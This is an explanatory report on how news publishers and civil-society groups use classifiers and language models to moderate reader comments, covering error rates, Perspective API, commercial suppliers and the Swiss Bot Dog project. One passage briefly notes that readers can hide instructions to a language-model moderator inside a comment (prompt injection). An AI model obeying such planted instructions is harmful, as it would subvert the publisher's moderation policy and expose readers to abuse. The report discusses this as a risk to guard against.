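# Automated Moderation of News Comments: How Publishers and Civil-Society Groups Deploy Classifiers

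## Comment sections, classifiers and the people involved

A comment section is the space under an online news article where readers write about the article and answer one another. Moderation is deciding which of those comments the public sees. Large sites receive more comments than their staff can moderate by hand. The free Swiss news site 20 Minuten receives about 10,000 a day, according to Porchet's *Leserkommentare* (2026), a survey of Swiss publishers. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take almost 28 hours. Every publisher in the survey uses artificial intelligence for part of the job, though they differ widely in how much they let the software decide alone. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category, such as "hate speech" or "not hate speech".

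### Why publishers moderate, and why many gave up

According to KQED's *No Comment! Why More News Sites Are Dumping Their Comment Sections*, when news organisations moved online in the late 1990s and early 2000s, many editors hoped that comments would bring in a wider range of people than letters to the editor had. Comments also brought abuse. In a series of analyses that KQED describes, readers who saw uncivil comments under an article trusted the article less, which became known as the "nasty effect". Earlier research that Rajadesingan (2026) reviews in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* found that toxic comments also hurt a publisher's brand and discouraged other readers from taking part.

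Editors also have legal and professional duties. In Britain, a careless comment under a crime story can be contempt of court because it may prejudice a jury. Whitelaw recalls in *Why newsrooms are taking comments seriously again* that judging this risk was part of his daily work running comments at The Times of London. In *Bør mediene legge ned kommentarfeltene?*, Husøy and Nybø (2026), who run the Norwegian editors' association, remind their colleagues that Norway's press code obliges editors to remove posts that breach good press practice as soon as they can.

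Publishers also have a commercial interest in comments. Whitelaw writes that regular commenters at The Times read more articles and renewed their subscriptions, and the Financial Times found that people who comment are up to 48 times more engaged than people who don't. Neither observation proves that commenting makes readers loyal, because people who comment were probably keen readers to begin with.

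Many publishers still decided that comment sections were not worth keeping. Reuters, which had published two million stories the year before, ended its comments on 7 November 2014, according to Digiday's *4 publishers that killed their comment sections in 2014* (2014). The American broadcaster NPR opened its comment sections in 2008 and announced their end in August 2016, writing that they were "not providing a useful experience for the vast majority of our users" (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *NPR closes comments section*, 2016). By then CNN, The Verge and the Toronto Star had made the same choice, according to WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers. The Philadelphia Inquirer removed comments from most of its stories in February 2021, Poynter (2021) reported. In *Measuring and Characterizing Hate Speech on News Websites*, Zannettou, ElSherief and colleagues (2020)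 checked 64 news sites popular on the forums Reddit and 4chan and found that 34 had no comments in June 2018.

*Killing the Comments* (2021) identified 28 British and American outlets that had removed comments, only 15 of which had published an explanation. The most common reasons given were incivility and misinformation. Most of the statements directed readers to social media, especially Facebook, but none discussed the power this gave the companies that run it. Public statements show which reasons an outlet thought respectable, so they are weak evidence of motive. Even so, the legal news site Above the Law cited its small staff and the toll on its moderators. In *Towards Automated News Comment Moderation*, Dubèl, Boukes and colleagues (2025) attribute the closures to the volume of comments. Whitelaw says publishers often claimed without data that readers preferred to talk on social media.

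Whitelaw also describes a modest revival of comment sections. The Washington Post relaunched its commenting platform for subscribers in late 2024, and Wired made comments part of its subscription offer. He attributes the revival to lost advertising revenue, the decline of social media and new AI tools. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, likewise describes AI as essential for preventing the total closure of comment sections, where up to 20% of comments may be uncivil.

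Whether to close comment sections is still disputed. In August 2026 Husøy and Nybø answered Gaute Børstad Skjervø, leader of the Norwegian Labour Party's youth wing, who wanted responsible media to get rid of them. They argued that closing the sections would leave the discussion to platforms with quite different interests. They also reported that most of their members no longer open every article to comments, and that many close the sections at night. In September the Oslo editors' association put the question to four editors in a public debate, which Journalisten's *Redaktørene svarer om kommentarfelt* (2026) announced.

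### Before or after publication

A publisher that keeps its comment section has to choose when to check comments. Under pre-moderation, comments appear only after someone approves them. According to Rajadesingan, The New York Times does this for all its comment sections and The Guardian for some sensitive articles. Most organisations mainly use post-moderation, where comments appear at once and moderators review only those that other readers report. The art magazine Hyperallergic also publishes comments first. Under its house rules, set out in Gueyikian's *Comment Policy* (2012), it may remove a comment if the writer abuses others, swears excessively or posts an unexplained link.

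Pre-moderation gives editors the most control but takes the most labour. Post-moderation takes less, but an abusive comment stays up until somebody complains, and readers do not always object to the same things as editors. *Hateful Commenting Online*, Kramp and Weichert's study of German newsrooms, found that nearly all comments arrive on the first day after an article appears. Under either method, moderators who take a day to act on a comment do so after most of the discussion is over.

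Software changes this trade-off because it can check a comment before publication without making the reader wait. The early tools were lists of forbidden words, which catch swear words but miss insults that contain none. In the second half of the 2010s publishers turned to trained classifiers, which learn from thousands of comments that people have already labelled. Jigsaw, a Google unit, opened its free scoring service, Perspective, in 2017. The purpose of the tools shifted in the same period. *From healthy communities to toxic debates* (Paßmann, Helmond and Jansma, 2022) followed the website of the commenting company Disqus from 2007 to 2021 and found that its stated aim changed from highlighting good comments to protecting discussions from "toxic" ones. The newest option is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which can apply a rule written in ordinary language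 without first being trained on examples. Word lists are still in use, but *Deliberative Kommentarqualität auf Social Media* (2025), a study of 4,062 comments, found that a stricter AI word filter had no measurable influence on the quality of comments.

### One comment, from submission to decision

Suppose a news site reports that a city has bought faulty trams from abroad, and a reader comments, "Send the whole lot back where they came from." The site passes the comment to a classifier, which returns a score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score means that the text looks more like the rule-breaking comments in the training data.

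The publisher decides how the score is used by setting thresholds, the scores at which the system changes what it does with a comment. Suppose this publisher sets two, so that comments below 0.30 appear immediately, comments above 0.90 are rejected without anyone reading them, and the rest go to a moderator. The tram comment, at 0.72, therefore reaches a moderator, who sees that "they" refers to trams and publishes it. This arrangement, in which software decides on some comments and people decide on the rest, is called hybrid moderation.

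A sentence that isn't hate speech under one article could be hate speech under a report about asylum seekers, but a classifier that reads only the comment gives it the same score, for example 0.72, in both places. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) makes this one of its main criticisms of Perspective.

Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies: of all comments that score 0.9, 90% break the rule. Perspective's scores are not calibrated, so a score of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance that the comment breaks the rule. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection that was half toxic, Hartmann and colleagues note, and no ordinary comment section has that proportion.

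### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is an acceptable comment that a filter flags, and a false negative is a rule-breaking comment that it lets through. Suppose a site gets 10,000 comments a day, of which 3% are hateful. If its filter catches 80% of the hateful comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces 60 false negatives and 485 false positives a day.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
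|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of all rule-breaking comments that the filter flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that break the rule, here 240 of 725, or 33%, so two out of three flags are false alarms. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low. Here it is 47 on a scale of 0 to 100.

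How does a filter that is wrong about only 5% of acceptable comments end up wrong about two thirds of its flags? Because hateful comments are rare. There are 9,700 acceptable comments and only 300 hateful ones, so a small slice of the big group outnumbers a large slice of the small group. In symbols, if *p* is the share of comments that are hateful, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable comments that the filter wrongly flags,

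precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

*f* would have to fall from 5% to about 2.5% for even half of the flags on this site to be right. Accuracy, the share of all comments that the filter sorts correctly, can be high even when most flags are wrong. This filter's accuracy is 94.5%, while a filter that never flagged anything would score 97%.

It follows that one piece of software can perform very differently at two publishers. Zannettou and colleagues estimated the share of hateful comments at 0.9% on the New York Times site and 15.3% on the conspiracy site Infowars. With the recall and false alarms of the example, precision would be 13% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one. (The estimates are rough. They cover comments that had survived whatever moderation each site did, and a fallible classifier did the counting.)

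Whether 33% precision is bad depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If the site deletes it automatically, it will delete 485 comments a day that are not hateful. If a moderator reads it first, the moderator has 725 comments to read each day instead of 10,000, which takes about two hours at ten seconds each, but nobody checks the 60 hateful comments that the classifier misses.

Publishers face the same choice with real filters. Before their count, Zannettou and colleagues tried two of Perspective's models on 100 random comments. The "toxicity" model had a recall of 84% and a precision of 53%, while the "severe toxicity" model had a recall of 52% and a precision of 71%. The first had the higher F1 score, 65% against 60%, but they chose the second because they cared more about not calling harmless comments hateful. F1 weighs precision and recall equally, and a publisher may have good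 reason not to. These figures are uncertain because the sample was small and the three researchers who labelled it reached an agreement of only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

### Hate speech, toxicity and rudeness

Some of that disagreement comes from the categories. Hate speech attacks people because of who they are, such as their religion, origin or gender, though the exact definition varies between laws and between house rules. Toxicity is broader. Jigsaw defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion, whoever they target. A comment can also be rude without driving anyone away. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows that the social network Bluesky has a separate moderation label, "rude", which covers crude or disrespectful language without constructive purpose.

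A publisher that installs a toxicity filter to stop hate speech will lose some lively arguments and keep some bigotry. "Only an idiot could have written this column" is toxic but isn't hate speech, while many house rules would treat the polite comment "I have nothing against Muslims, but they shouldn't be teaching our children" as hate speech. *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) describes filters marking heated but productive debate as toxic and missing politely phrased harassment, and reports that methods using large language models still struggled with context.

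The definition of toxicity also has a weakness because it rests on a prediction about how readers will react. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Toxic comments evidently keep some readers engaged, even though they drive others away.

### Who wants what

The publisher wants comments that keep subscribers and stay within the law, at a cost it can justify. Its software supplier wants one product that suits many customers, and also has other plans. Jigsaw, for example, is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to falling demand and new priorities.

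Universities bring expertise and want data and findings they can publish. Dubèl and colleagues, for instance, collected 3.3 million social media comments addressed to 18 Dutch news outlets. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and other civil-society groups mostly want less abuse and a better tone. Kramp and Weichert advise newsrooms to look out for #ichbinhier ("I'm here"), a German Facebook group whose members go into hostile threads and argue back.

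Kramp and Weichert found that moderators often have seconds to decide on a comment, while reading racism and calls for violence that are sometimes aimed at them personally. Whitelaw writes that six moderators covered every hour of the week at The Times, and that many quit because they saw no career in the job. In the interview studies that Rajadesingan summarises, moderators want software to take over routine cases, explain its results and let them overrule it. They trust it least with ambiguous cases.

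Commenters want their comments published, or at least to learn why they weren't. A reader of the Basler Zeitung wrote "Danke, Rudi!" ("Thanks, Rudi!") under a column by Rudolf Strahm and was notified that he had broken the comment rules. Porchet reports that he sent this and other examples to the newsroom of Tamedia, the paper's publisher, and never got an answer. Tamedia told her that with thousands of comments a day it could not rule out such mistakes. Some commenters act in bad faith, however. Interviewees in *Transparenz-Check*, a study by Germany's media regulators (die medienanstalten), complained of trolls, fake accounts and coordinated floods of comments, often set off by a post on Telegram. They considered bots a fairly minor problem.

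The person under attack may never have opened the comment section. Skjervø, who survived the 2011 terrorist attack on the island of Utøya, counted 30,000 hateful comments about himself in two months. Husøy and Nybø, who want to keep comments open, concede that abuse on this scale can drive people out of politics. For him, deleting a comment the next morning is too late. The Basel reader has the opposite complaint. According to the American Press Institute, NPR heard both kinds before it closed its comment section. Some people complained that its outside moderators were censoring them, and others that commenters were harassing them. A stricter filter would have reduced the harassment but led to more complaints about censorship.

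## Choosing who builds and runs the filter

A publisher that wants software to check its comments has four main options. It can use a free scoring service, pay a commercial supplier, train its own model, or give its house rules to a large language model. The choice determines who can change the filter later and who can find out why it rejected a comment.

### Perspective, the free service

For most of the past decade, Perspective was the cheapest way to start. The publisher's website sends it the text of a comment, and about a tenth of a second later it returns scores for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 languages, all free of charge. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used the service, almost two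 billion times a day, and The New York Times tripled the number of articles open to comments. These are Jigsaw's own figures, and the last doesn't show how much of the increase the software caused. Perspective stopped taking new users in February 2026, ahead of its closure, but later tools reuse its training data and its definition of toxicity.

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) uses interviews, documentation and published code to reconstruct how Jigsaw built Perspective. The idea grew out of a meeting with women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. Jigsaw paid crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fee, to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Some of the comments came from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged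 their ratings into a single label. A neural network then learned which combinations of words went with which labels.

Conversation AI, the Jigsaw team behind Perspective, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that every rater found rude may well score higher than a veiled threat that only some of them noticed. The scores also aren't calibrated, so a publisher can use them to rank comments but has to check a sample of its own comments to learn how many of those scoring above 0.9 break its rules.

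The raters also worked from a looser definition than the one Jigsaw published. Hartmann and colleagues point out that raters could call a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave, while the published definition requires both.

Jigsaw later replaced the model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor that reads text byte by byte instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, which makes misspellings and emojis less effective at hiding toxic language. Jigsaw trained it first on web pages and 4.6 billion comments and messages to learn general patterns, then on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English, to recognise toxicity. Some of this text came from Perspective's customers. The service stored the comments it received unless the customer switched storage off, and Rieder and Skop argue that publishers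 provided their data in exchange for the free service.

### What Rieder and Skop made of it

Rieder and Skop found two conflicting ways of organising the work. One was cooperative. Jigsaw published code, data and research papers, ran public competitions to improve the model (4,500 teams entered the first), and let each publisher decide how to use the scores, though it advised against fully automated moderation. Outsiders could test the service by sending it sentences. When they found that it scored harmless comments containing words like "gay" as highly toxic, Jigsaw worked on the problem.

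The other was dependence on a large technology company. News publishers already relied on Google for search traffic, advertising income and audience statistics, and they could come to rely on it for moderation too. They were not all equally dependent, though. A local paper had little to bargain with, but the New York Times had an archive of 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. It gave the archive to Jigsaw, which used it to build a second family of models. These were designed to detect things the newspaper's moderators cared about, including attacks on the author, incoherent comments and comments likely to be rejected. Other news outlets then used the model that predicted rejection to promote good discussion, which spread one newspaper's idea of quality to sites that had never discussed it.

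Customers could choose among the models, set their own thresholds and send in corrections, but they couldn't add a category or see all the training data. Jigsaw published a formal model description only for the English toxicity model. The service could score separate passages of a long comment, but it didn't explain its scores. Rieder and Skop also asked what would happen if Google stopped the project. Five years later, Google is stopping it, and Jigsaw has told customers that it won't directly help them move to another tool.

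Whoever owns it, a shared model has another problem, because no single setting can suit every reader. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A model's scores can also vary between languages. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, report that models trained mainly on English often do badly in other languages, so a publisher in Vienna or Delhi should ask for results in its own language.

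Free alternatives have similar weaknesses. OpenAI runs a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories, but Hartmann and colleagues warn that the model behind it may change while its name stays the same. Detoxify, an open classifier that publishers can run themselves, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions. According to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

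### Commercial suppliers

Commercial suppliers usually sell more than a score for each comment. They may also provide the comment section itself, a screen where moderators review doubtful comments, and sometimes the moderators. Two European suppliers, Logora and Utopia Analytics, offer products that work quite differently.

Logora, a French company, offers one classifier to all its customers. According to Logora's *AI content moderation for publishers* (2026), the model was trained on about 45,000 labelled examples from publishers' comments. Each publisher adapts it by adjusting the thresholds and editing two word lists, one that triggers automatic rejection and one that sends a comment to a moderator. All publishers share the same six reasons for rejection, which include incivility, personal attack or hate, and repetition.

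Utopia Analytics, a Finnish company, trains a model on each customer's own past decisions. Its *Utopia AI for News media* describes a process in which the publisher provides its standards and moderation data, connects the service to its publishing system and has its own staff check the results. Training on past decisions can capture house rules that nobody has written down. However, a change to the rules doesn't change the filter until the model has been trained on decisions made under the new rules.

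Logora says its software handles about 85% of comments on publishers' sites without a human. This supplier's figure measures how many comments the software decides, not how many it decides correctly. Any publisher can raise the share by moving its thresholds so that fewer comments count as doubtful. On a site with 10,000 comments a day, the software would decide 8,500 without a moderator checking them, and a 2% error rate would mean 170 mistakes a day. A buyer should ask for precision and recall on a sample of its own comments. Utopia paid for the series of articles about the Financial Times's use of its software, so buyers should be equally cautious about the success figures in those articles.

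Some suppliers rely on other suppliers. Hartmann and colleagues list OpenWeb, a large commenting company, among the businesses that built Google's Perspective into their systems. Coral, commenting software owned by Vox Media, also built in Perspective. By its own count, Coral served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries when Rieder and Skop wrote about it. A newspaper could therefore depend on Google without dealing with it directly. Logora runs its moderation partly on models from the French company Mistral and hosts the data in France.

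Where comments are processed matters because they are personal data. Under European data protection law, the publisher is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is a "processor", which follows the publisher's instructions under a written contract. Logora offers such a contract and says it doesn't resell readers' data. It also points out that sending comments to servers in the United States can create legal problems for European publishers. Logora sells hosting in Europe, so it has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but publishers still need to know where their readers' comments go.

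### Training a model of one's own

A publisher that has moderated comments for years already has the main thing it needs to build a classifier, a record of what its moderators accepted and rejected. The Washington Post used its record to build a filter called ModBot, which it announced in 2017. The Austrian daily Der Standard worked with the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI) to release about a million reader posts for research as the One Million Posts Corpus. Moderators had deleted 62,320 of the posts, and professional moderators labeled 11,773 posts in more detail, for example as off-topic or discriminatory.

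In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (2025), Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues used this collection to test how well a model can predict the moderation decisions of Der Standard, where Krejca works. They took all the deleted posts and an equal number that had stayed online, so guessing would be right half the time. A neural network given only the comment was right 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than a much simpler method based on counting words. When the network was also given the article's title and topic, its accuracy rose to 70.3%. Adding the share of the writer's earlier posts that had stayed online raised it to 73.3%, the best result in the study.

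The last step makes the model more accurate by basing its decisions on the writer as well as the comment, so two people who write the same sentence can get different results. A moderator may do the same with a known troublemaker, but a reader whose earlier posts were wrongly deleted would find it harder to get the next one published. Krejca and colleagues list the fairness of this measure as a concern.

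The accuracy figures also overstate how well the models would work in a real comment section, because moderators had deleted half the posts in the sample, compared with 5.8% in the whole collection. The best model caught 69% of the deleted posts and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the others. If it did equally well on comments in their real proportions, only about 15% of its flags would be correct. The flags would be a poor basis for automatic deletion, though they could help moderators decide what to read first.

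An in-house model also can't be more precise than the records it learned from. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at The New York Times, told Rieder and Skop that his team had rejected most comments under a single label, "inflammatory", and would have used finer labels had they known that a machine would learn from them. Der Standard removes posts for irrelevance, personal data or legal reasons as well as for insults, and a record marked only "deleted" doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

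A publisher that builds its own filter has full control of it and can look at every training example, change the categories and keep readers' comments on its own servers. But it has to employ engineers to build and maintain the model, which few local papers can afford. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw had only about 50 employees. They suggest that publishers could form alliances, or that publicly funded institutions or civil-society groups could run moderation services for them.

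### Giving the house rules to a language model

A publisher that uses a large language model can skip the training. It puts its rules and the comment in a prompt, the instructions given to the model, and asks whether the comment breaks the rules. An editor can change the policy by rewriting a sentence. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) call this approach "policy-as-prompt" in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*.

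The publisher can rent a general model that runs on its developer's servers, or it can run an open-weight model on its own machines, using files the developer has released. Some open-weight models are made for checking text against a policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) lists three that apply whatever policy the user supplies: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Mistral's much smaller Shieldstral. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes with its own policy, so it suits only a publisher whose rules match that policy. Language coverage also varies. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), Google's ShieldGemma works only in English. Developers built many of these models to screen conversations with chatbots, so good results on that task are weak evidence of how well a model will handle comments under a story on asylum policy.

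The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) describes an earlier test of five language models on the rules of 95 Reddit communities, in which the commercial models did about as well as human moderators. They also clearly beat Perspective at detecting toxic comments, with an accuracy of 70% to 73%. Krejca and colleagues got worse results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was right 61% to 64% of the time on Der Standard's posts, less often than any model they had trained themselves. Adding a short summary of the forum rules raised its recall from 73% to 82% but lowered its precision from 60% to 57%, so the model became stricter without getting better at telling good posts from bad. It sometimes gave no usable answer. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to current models, but any publisher with an archive can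 repeat the test.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested much newer models on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers had called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Given the same question and definitions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, and the larger Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a sample. At these rates, on a site with 10,000 comments a day, Haiku would send moderators 2,200 comments a day, compared with 760 for the crowd workers.

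The word "you" caused many of the extra flags. Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some degree, even when they flagged no more comments overall than the crowd did. Showing Haiku the comment being answered didn't eliminate the bias either. This is a bad mistake for a publisher because people say "you" when they answer each other, and a filter that holds back replies slows the conversation that the comment section exists for.

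This result calls for caution because the crowd's majority is one opinion about what is toxic, and the raters often disagreed among themselves. The models were also classifying comments by a general notion of toxicity. House rules that explicitly allow readers to address one another might produce fewer false alarms, but a publisher would have to test this.

When Yue and Vance gave Haiku the same comments again in a later batch, 2.4% of the verdicts changed, or 240 out of 10,000. Switching to another model can have a much larger effect. *xList-Hate* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that different language models often disagree markedly about the same content. A publisher that switches models may therefore end up with a different moderation policy, even if it keeps the same prompt.

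Neumann and colleagues argue that a prompt can't guarantee how a model will behave, because the developer's instructions take priority over the publisher's and a reader can hide instructions to the model inside a comment (prompt injection). They conclude that language models should only assist human decisions, partly because a model can't take responsibility for what it does. That last point applies to every filter in this section, including a list of swear words, but hidden instructions and competing prompts are problems only for language models. A language model can also write out a reason for each decision, which Perspective never did. However, *xList-Hate* notes that most such explanations are produced after the decision, so a plausible reason doesn't prove how the model reached it.

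Developers of rented models generally charge by the amount of text, and the publisher must send its rules with every comment. With 1,000 words of rules and an average comment of 50 words, checking 10,000 comments a day means processing 10.5 million words, only half a million of them written by readers. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, while models that reason at length before answering increase it. A smaller model trained on examples may be both cheaper and better. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* reports that small open-weight models given extra training on the task reached 72.5% to 77.9% accuracy and consistently beat larger models without that training. A publisher with an archive of moderation decisions can therefore combine this option with the previous one.

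### The options side by side

| Option | What the publisher supplies | Who can change the filter | Where comments go | Main cost | What the publisher can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (closing) | Only the comments | Jigsaw; the publisher sets thresholds | Google's servers | None | Scores and partial documentation |
| Commercial supplier | House rules, sometimes past decisions | The supplier; the publisher adjusts settings or gives feedback | The supplier's servers | Fee | Whatever the contract allows |
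| Own model | Thousands of past decisions | The publisher | Its own or rented servers | Engineers and labelling | Everything, including training data |
| Rented language model | Written rules and test comments | The publisher edits the prompt; the developer changes the model | The developer's servers | Fee by amount of text | Prompt and answers |
| Open-weight language model | Written rules and test comments | The publisher | Its own or rented servers | Hardware and engineers | Prompt, answers and model files |

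A small newsroom without engineers will probably have to buy from a supplier, and the contract will determine most of what the newsroom can control. A large publisher with a good archive has more reason to train its own model, especially if it publishes in a language other than English. Either can try prompting a language model within days and use the results as a benchmark. A supplier's product is hard to justify if it does no better than the prompted model on the publisher's own comments.

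### What to put in the contract

The publisher should have access to the logs. For every comment, they should show the text, the score, the threshold in force, the model version, and whether a word list, the classifier or a person made the decision. Without these, the publisher can't tell a reader like the one who wrote "Danke, Rudi!" what went wrong or count the filter's mistakes.

The publisher should also get notice before the supplier changes the model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without offering numbered versions that customers could keep using. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of test sentences with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. A news site that kept the same threshold could have become much more lenient overnight without anyone there deciding that it should. The contract should therefore give each version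 a number and let the publisher test a new one on its own comments before switching. The same terms should cover any model the supplier rents from another company, and the supplier should have to name those companies.

Every time moderators approve or reject a comment in a supplier's system, they produce a label that could train the next filter. The publisher should be able to export these labels at any time in an ordinary file format, with the comments, dates and reasons. The contract also has to specify whether the supplier may use the labels to improve its product for other customers, and who keeps a model trained on them. Perspective stored data unless the customer opted out, and a publisher should ask for storage to be off by default.

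The last term covers leaving the supplier. The publisher needs enough notice of a closure or price rise to run the old filter and its replacement side by side for some weeks, and a promise that the supplier will delete readers' data afterwards. A small publisher may not be able to negotiate any of this, but it can compare suppliers' standard terms before signing and export its labels every month, even if it has no plans to leave.

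## Working with civil-society groups and universities

A publisher that can't afford to build its own filter may be able to share the work with a university or an NGO. The partners contribute engineers, people to label comments and sometimes grant money, and the publisher contributes the comments. In a well-documented Swiss example, researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich worked with a women's federation and three national news sites to build Bot Dog, a hate speech classifier for German and French. *Human-in-the-Loop Hate Speech Classification in a Multilingual Context* (Kotarcic, Hangartner and colleagues, 2022) describes the project.

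### Why the Swiss built their own

The project began with alliance F, the umbrella organisation of Swiss women's associations. Morgane Bonvallat, who heads the project, told Leitenberg (*Bot Dog*, 2024) that the idea dates from 2019. Sophie Achermann, who ran alliance F's office until 2023, had become concerned about online hate, partly through a United Nations session on violence against women. A fund of the Swiss retailer Migros paid for the launch in 2020, according to alliance F's *Stop Hate Speech* (2023).

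A general toxicity filter is unlikely to catch some Swiss insults. *Turnhose* (gym shorts) and "the leased BMW" are used to mock men from the Balkans. "Balkonerin", as in a comment telling one to go home, is a pun on the Balkans and *Balkon* (balcony). In French, *bourbine* is an insult for a Swiss German. Nobody had yet compiled a labelled collection of Swiss hate speech that could be used to train a classifier to recognise such terms. Data protection rules also limited what the news sites could send to a commercial service, and regional publishers often had no engineers to build a classifier themselves.

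### The comments and the people who labelled them

The three news sites, which Kotarcic and colleagues don't name, donated their comments, including those that moderators had deleted. Deleted comments are valuable because an outsider who collects comments from a website finds only those that weren't deleted. Alliance F added comments it had gathered under news articles, and the researchers added tweets from accounts that followed at least five Swiss newspapers or politicians.

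The researchers then ignored the moderators' decisions and had every comment labelled afresh. Bot Dog therefore applies the project's own definition of hate speech, unlike the models trained on Der Standard's archive. The researchers started from the United Nations definition and widened it to include social status, political orientation and appearance, because Swiss commenters often attacked people on those grounds. Insults with no recognisable target group got a separate label, "toxic".

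The resulting collection contains 422,046 different comments and tweets:

| | Hate speech | Toxic only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German comments | 18,158 | 5,629 | 201,445 | 225,232 |
| French comments | 31,996 | 6,910 | 47,307 | 86,213 |
| German tweets | 22,859 | 9,107 | 51,885 | 83,851 |
| French tweets | 2,668 | 1,749 | 22,333 | 26,750 |
| Total | 75,681 | 23,395 | 322,970 | 422,046 |

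These numbers don't show how common hate speech is in Switzerland, because the researchers deliberately looked for it.

Alliance F credits a community of 1,200 volunteers with helping to develop the classifier, but 19 paid student assistants did most of the labelling. The volunteers' first batch came to 12,860 labels, about 3% of all those the project collected before deployment and in the tests that followed. A separate round, described in the University of Zurich's *Stop Hate Speech*, asked volunteers for another 1,500. Sixteen of the assistants, political science students in their twenties, labelled German text. The other three, who were science students, labelled most of the roughly 113,000 examples used to train the French half of Bot Dog. Most examples got only one label, so there was usually no second label to check it against.

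### The weekly loop

The volunteers marked a comment as hateful or toxic in only 366 of their 12,860 labels, less than 3%. At that rate, people would have to read about 35,000 comments to find 1,000 such comments. The researchers therefore used the unfinished classifier to select which comments people should read, a method called active learning.

Each week the researchers trained the classifier on everything labelled so far, using equal numbers of hateful and harmless examples, and then used it to score the unlabelled comments. They divided the highest-scoring comments among the students and checked the previous week's labels while the students worked. The checked labels went into the next week's training. This continued for nine weeks with German text and another nine with French, followed by three further rounds.

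The method saved a great deal of reading. About 4% of the comments sent to students were hateful or toxic in the first full week of German labelling, 15% by the seventh week, and 52% in the first full week of French. Some of the improvement came from switching models. The researchers began with a simple statistical method based on word counts and moved to the neural network they preferred once they had the roughly 14,500 training examples it needed to be usable. The French comments may also have contained more hate.

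The drawback is that people mostly see comments the classifier already suspects. If a new kind of insult gets a low score, the students don't review it, so the classifier has little chance to learn it. To look for such misses, the researchers had students read 15,000 comments that the classifier had sorted as harmless. They found 128 hateful or toxic ones, less than 1%. Because most comments are sorted as harmless, the filter would still miss around 80 a day on a site with 10,000 daily comments if the same rate held.

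### One app for moderators and volunteers

After deployment, the people using the classifier took over labeling from the students. New comments and tweets arrived at the universities' servers at regular intervals, and an app listed them with the highest scores first. Moderators and alliance F's volunteers could use the app to confirm or reject the classifier's labels and reply to hateful comments. Their decisions were saved in the database and used in the next round of training, which could start after a set time or a set number of new labels.

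Collecting fresh labels from work that moderators and volunteers already do is sensible, but it means both groups train the filter, and they may well want different things from it. A volunteer who spends an evening looking for hate is likely to flag more comments than a moderator who has to keep a discussion going. Kotarcic and colleagues expect the users to "progressively de-bias or at least shift the bias" of a system that began with students' judgements, and a shift is the safer prediction. A publisher that joins such a scheme should ask whether its own moderators' decisions count for more on its own site. Otherwise, outside volunteers' decisions could make its filter stricter.

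The publishers' confidentiality agreements also prevented the researchers from uploading the comments to a commercial cloud service, so they trained on the university's computers, where they sometimes waited up to a week for a turn. They couldn't release the data or the code either, whereas Der Standard's archive is open to researchers. Bot Dog's F1 score was 80.5 by the end of the project, on test data with about as many hateful examples as harmless ones, but outsiders can't repeat the test. The researchers reported that accuracy usually fell on comments from another outlet or a later period.

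### From a project to a foundation

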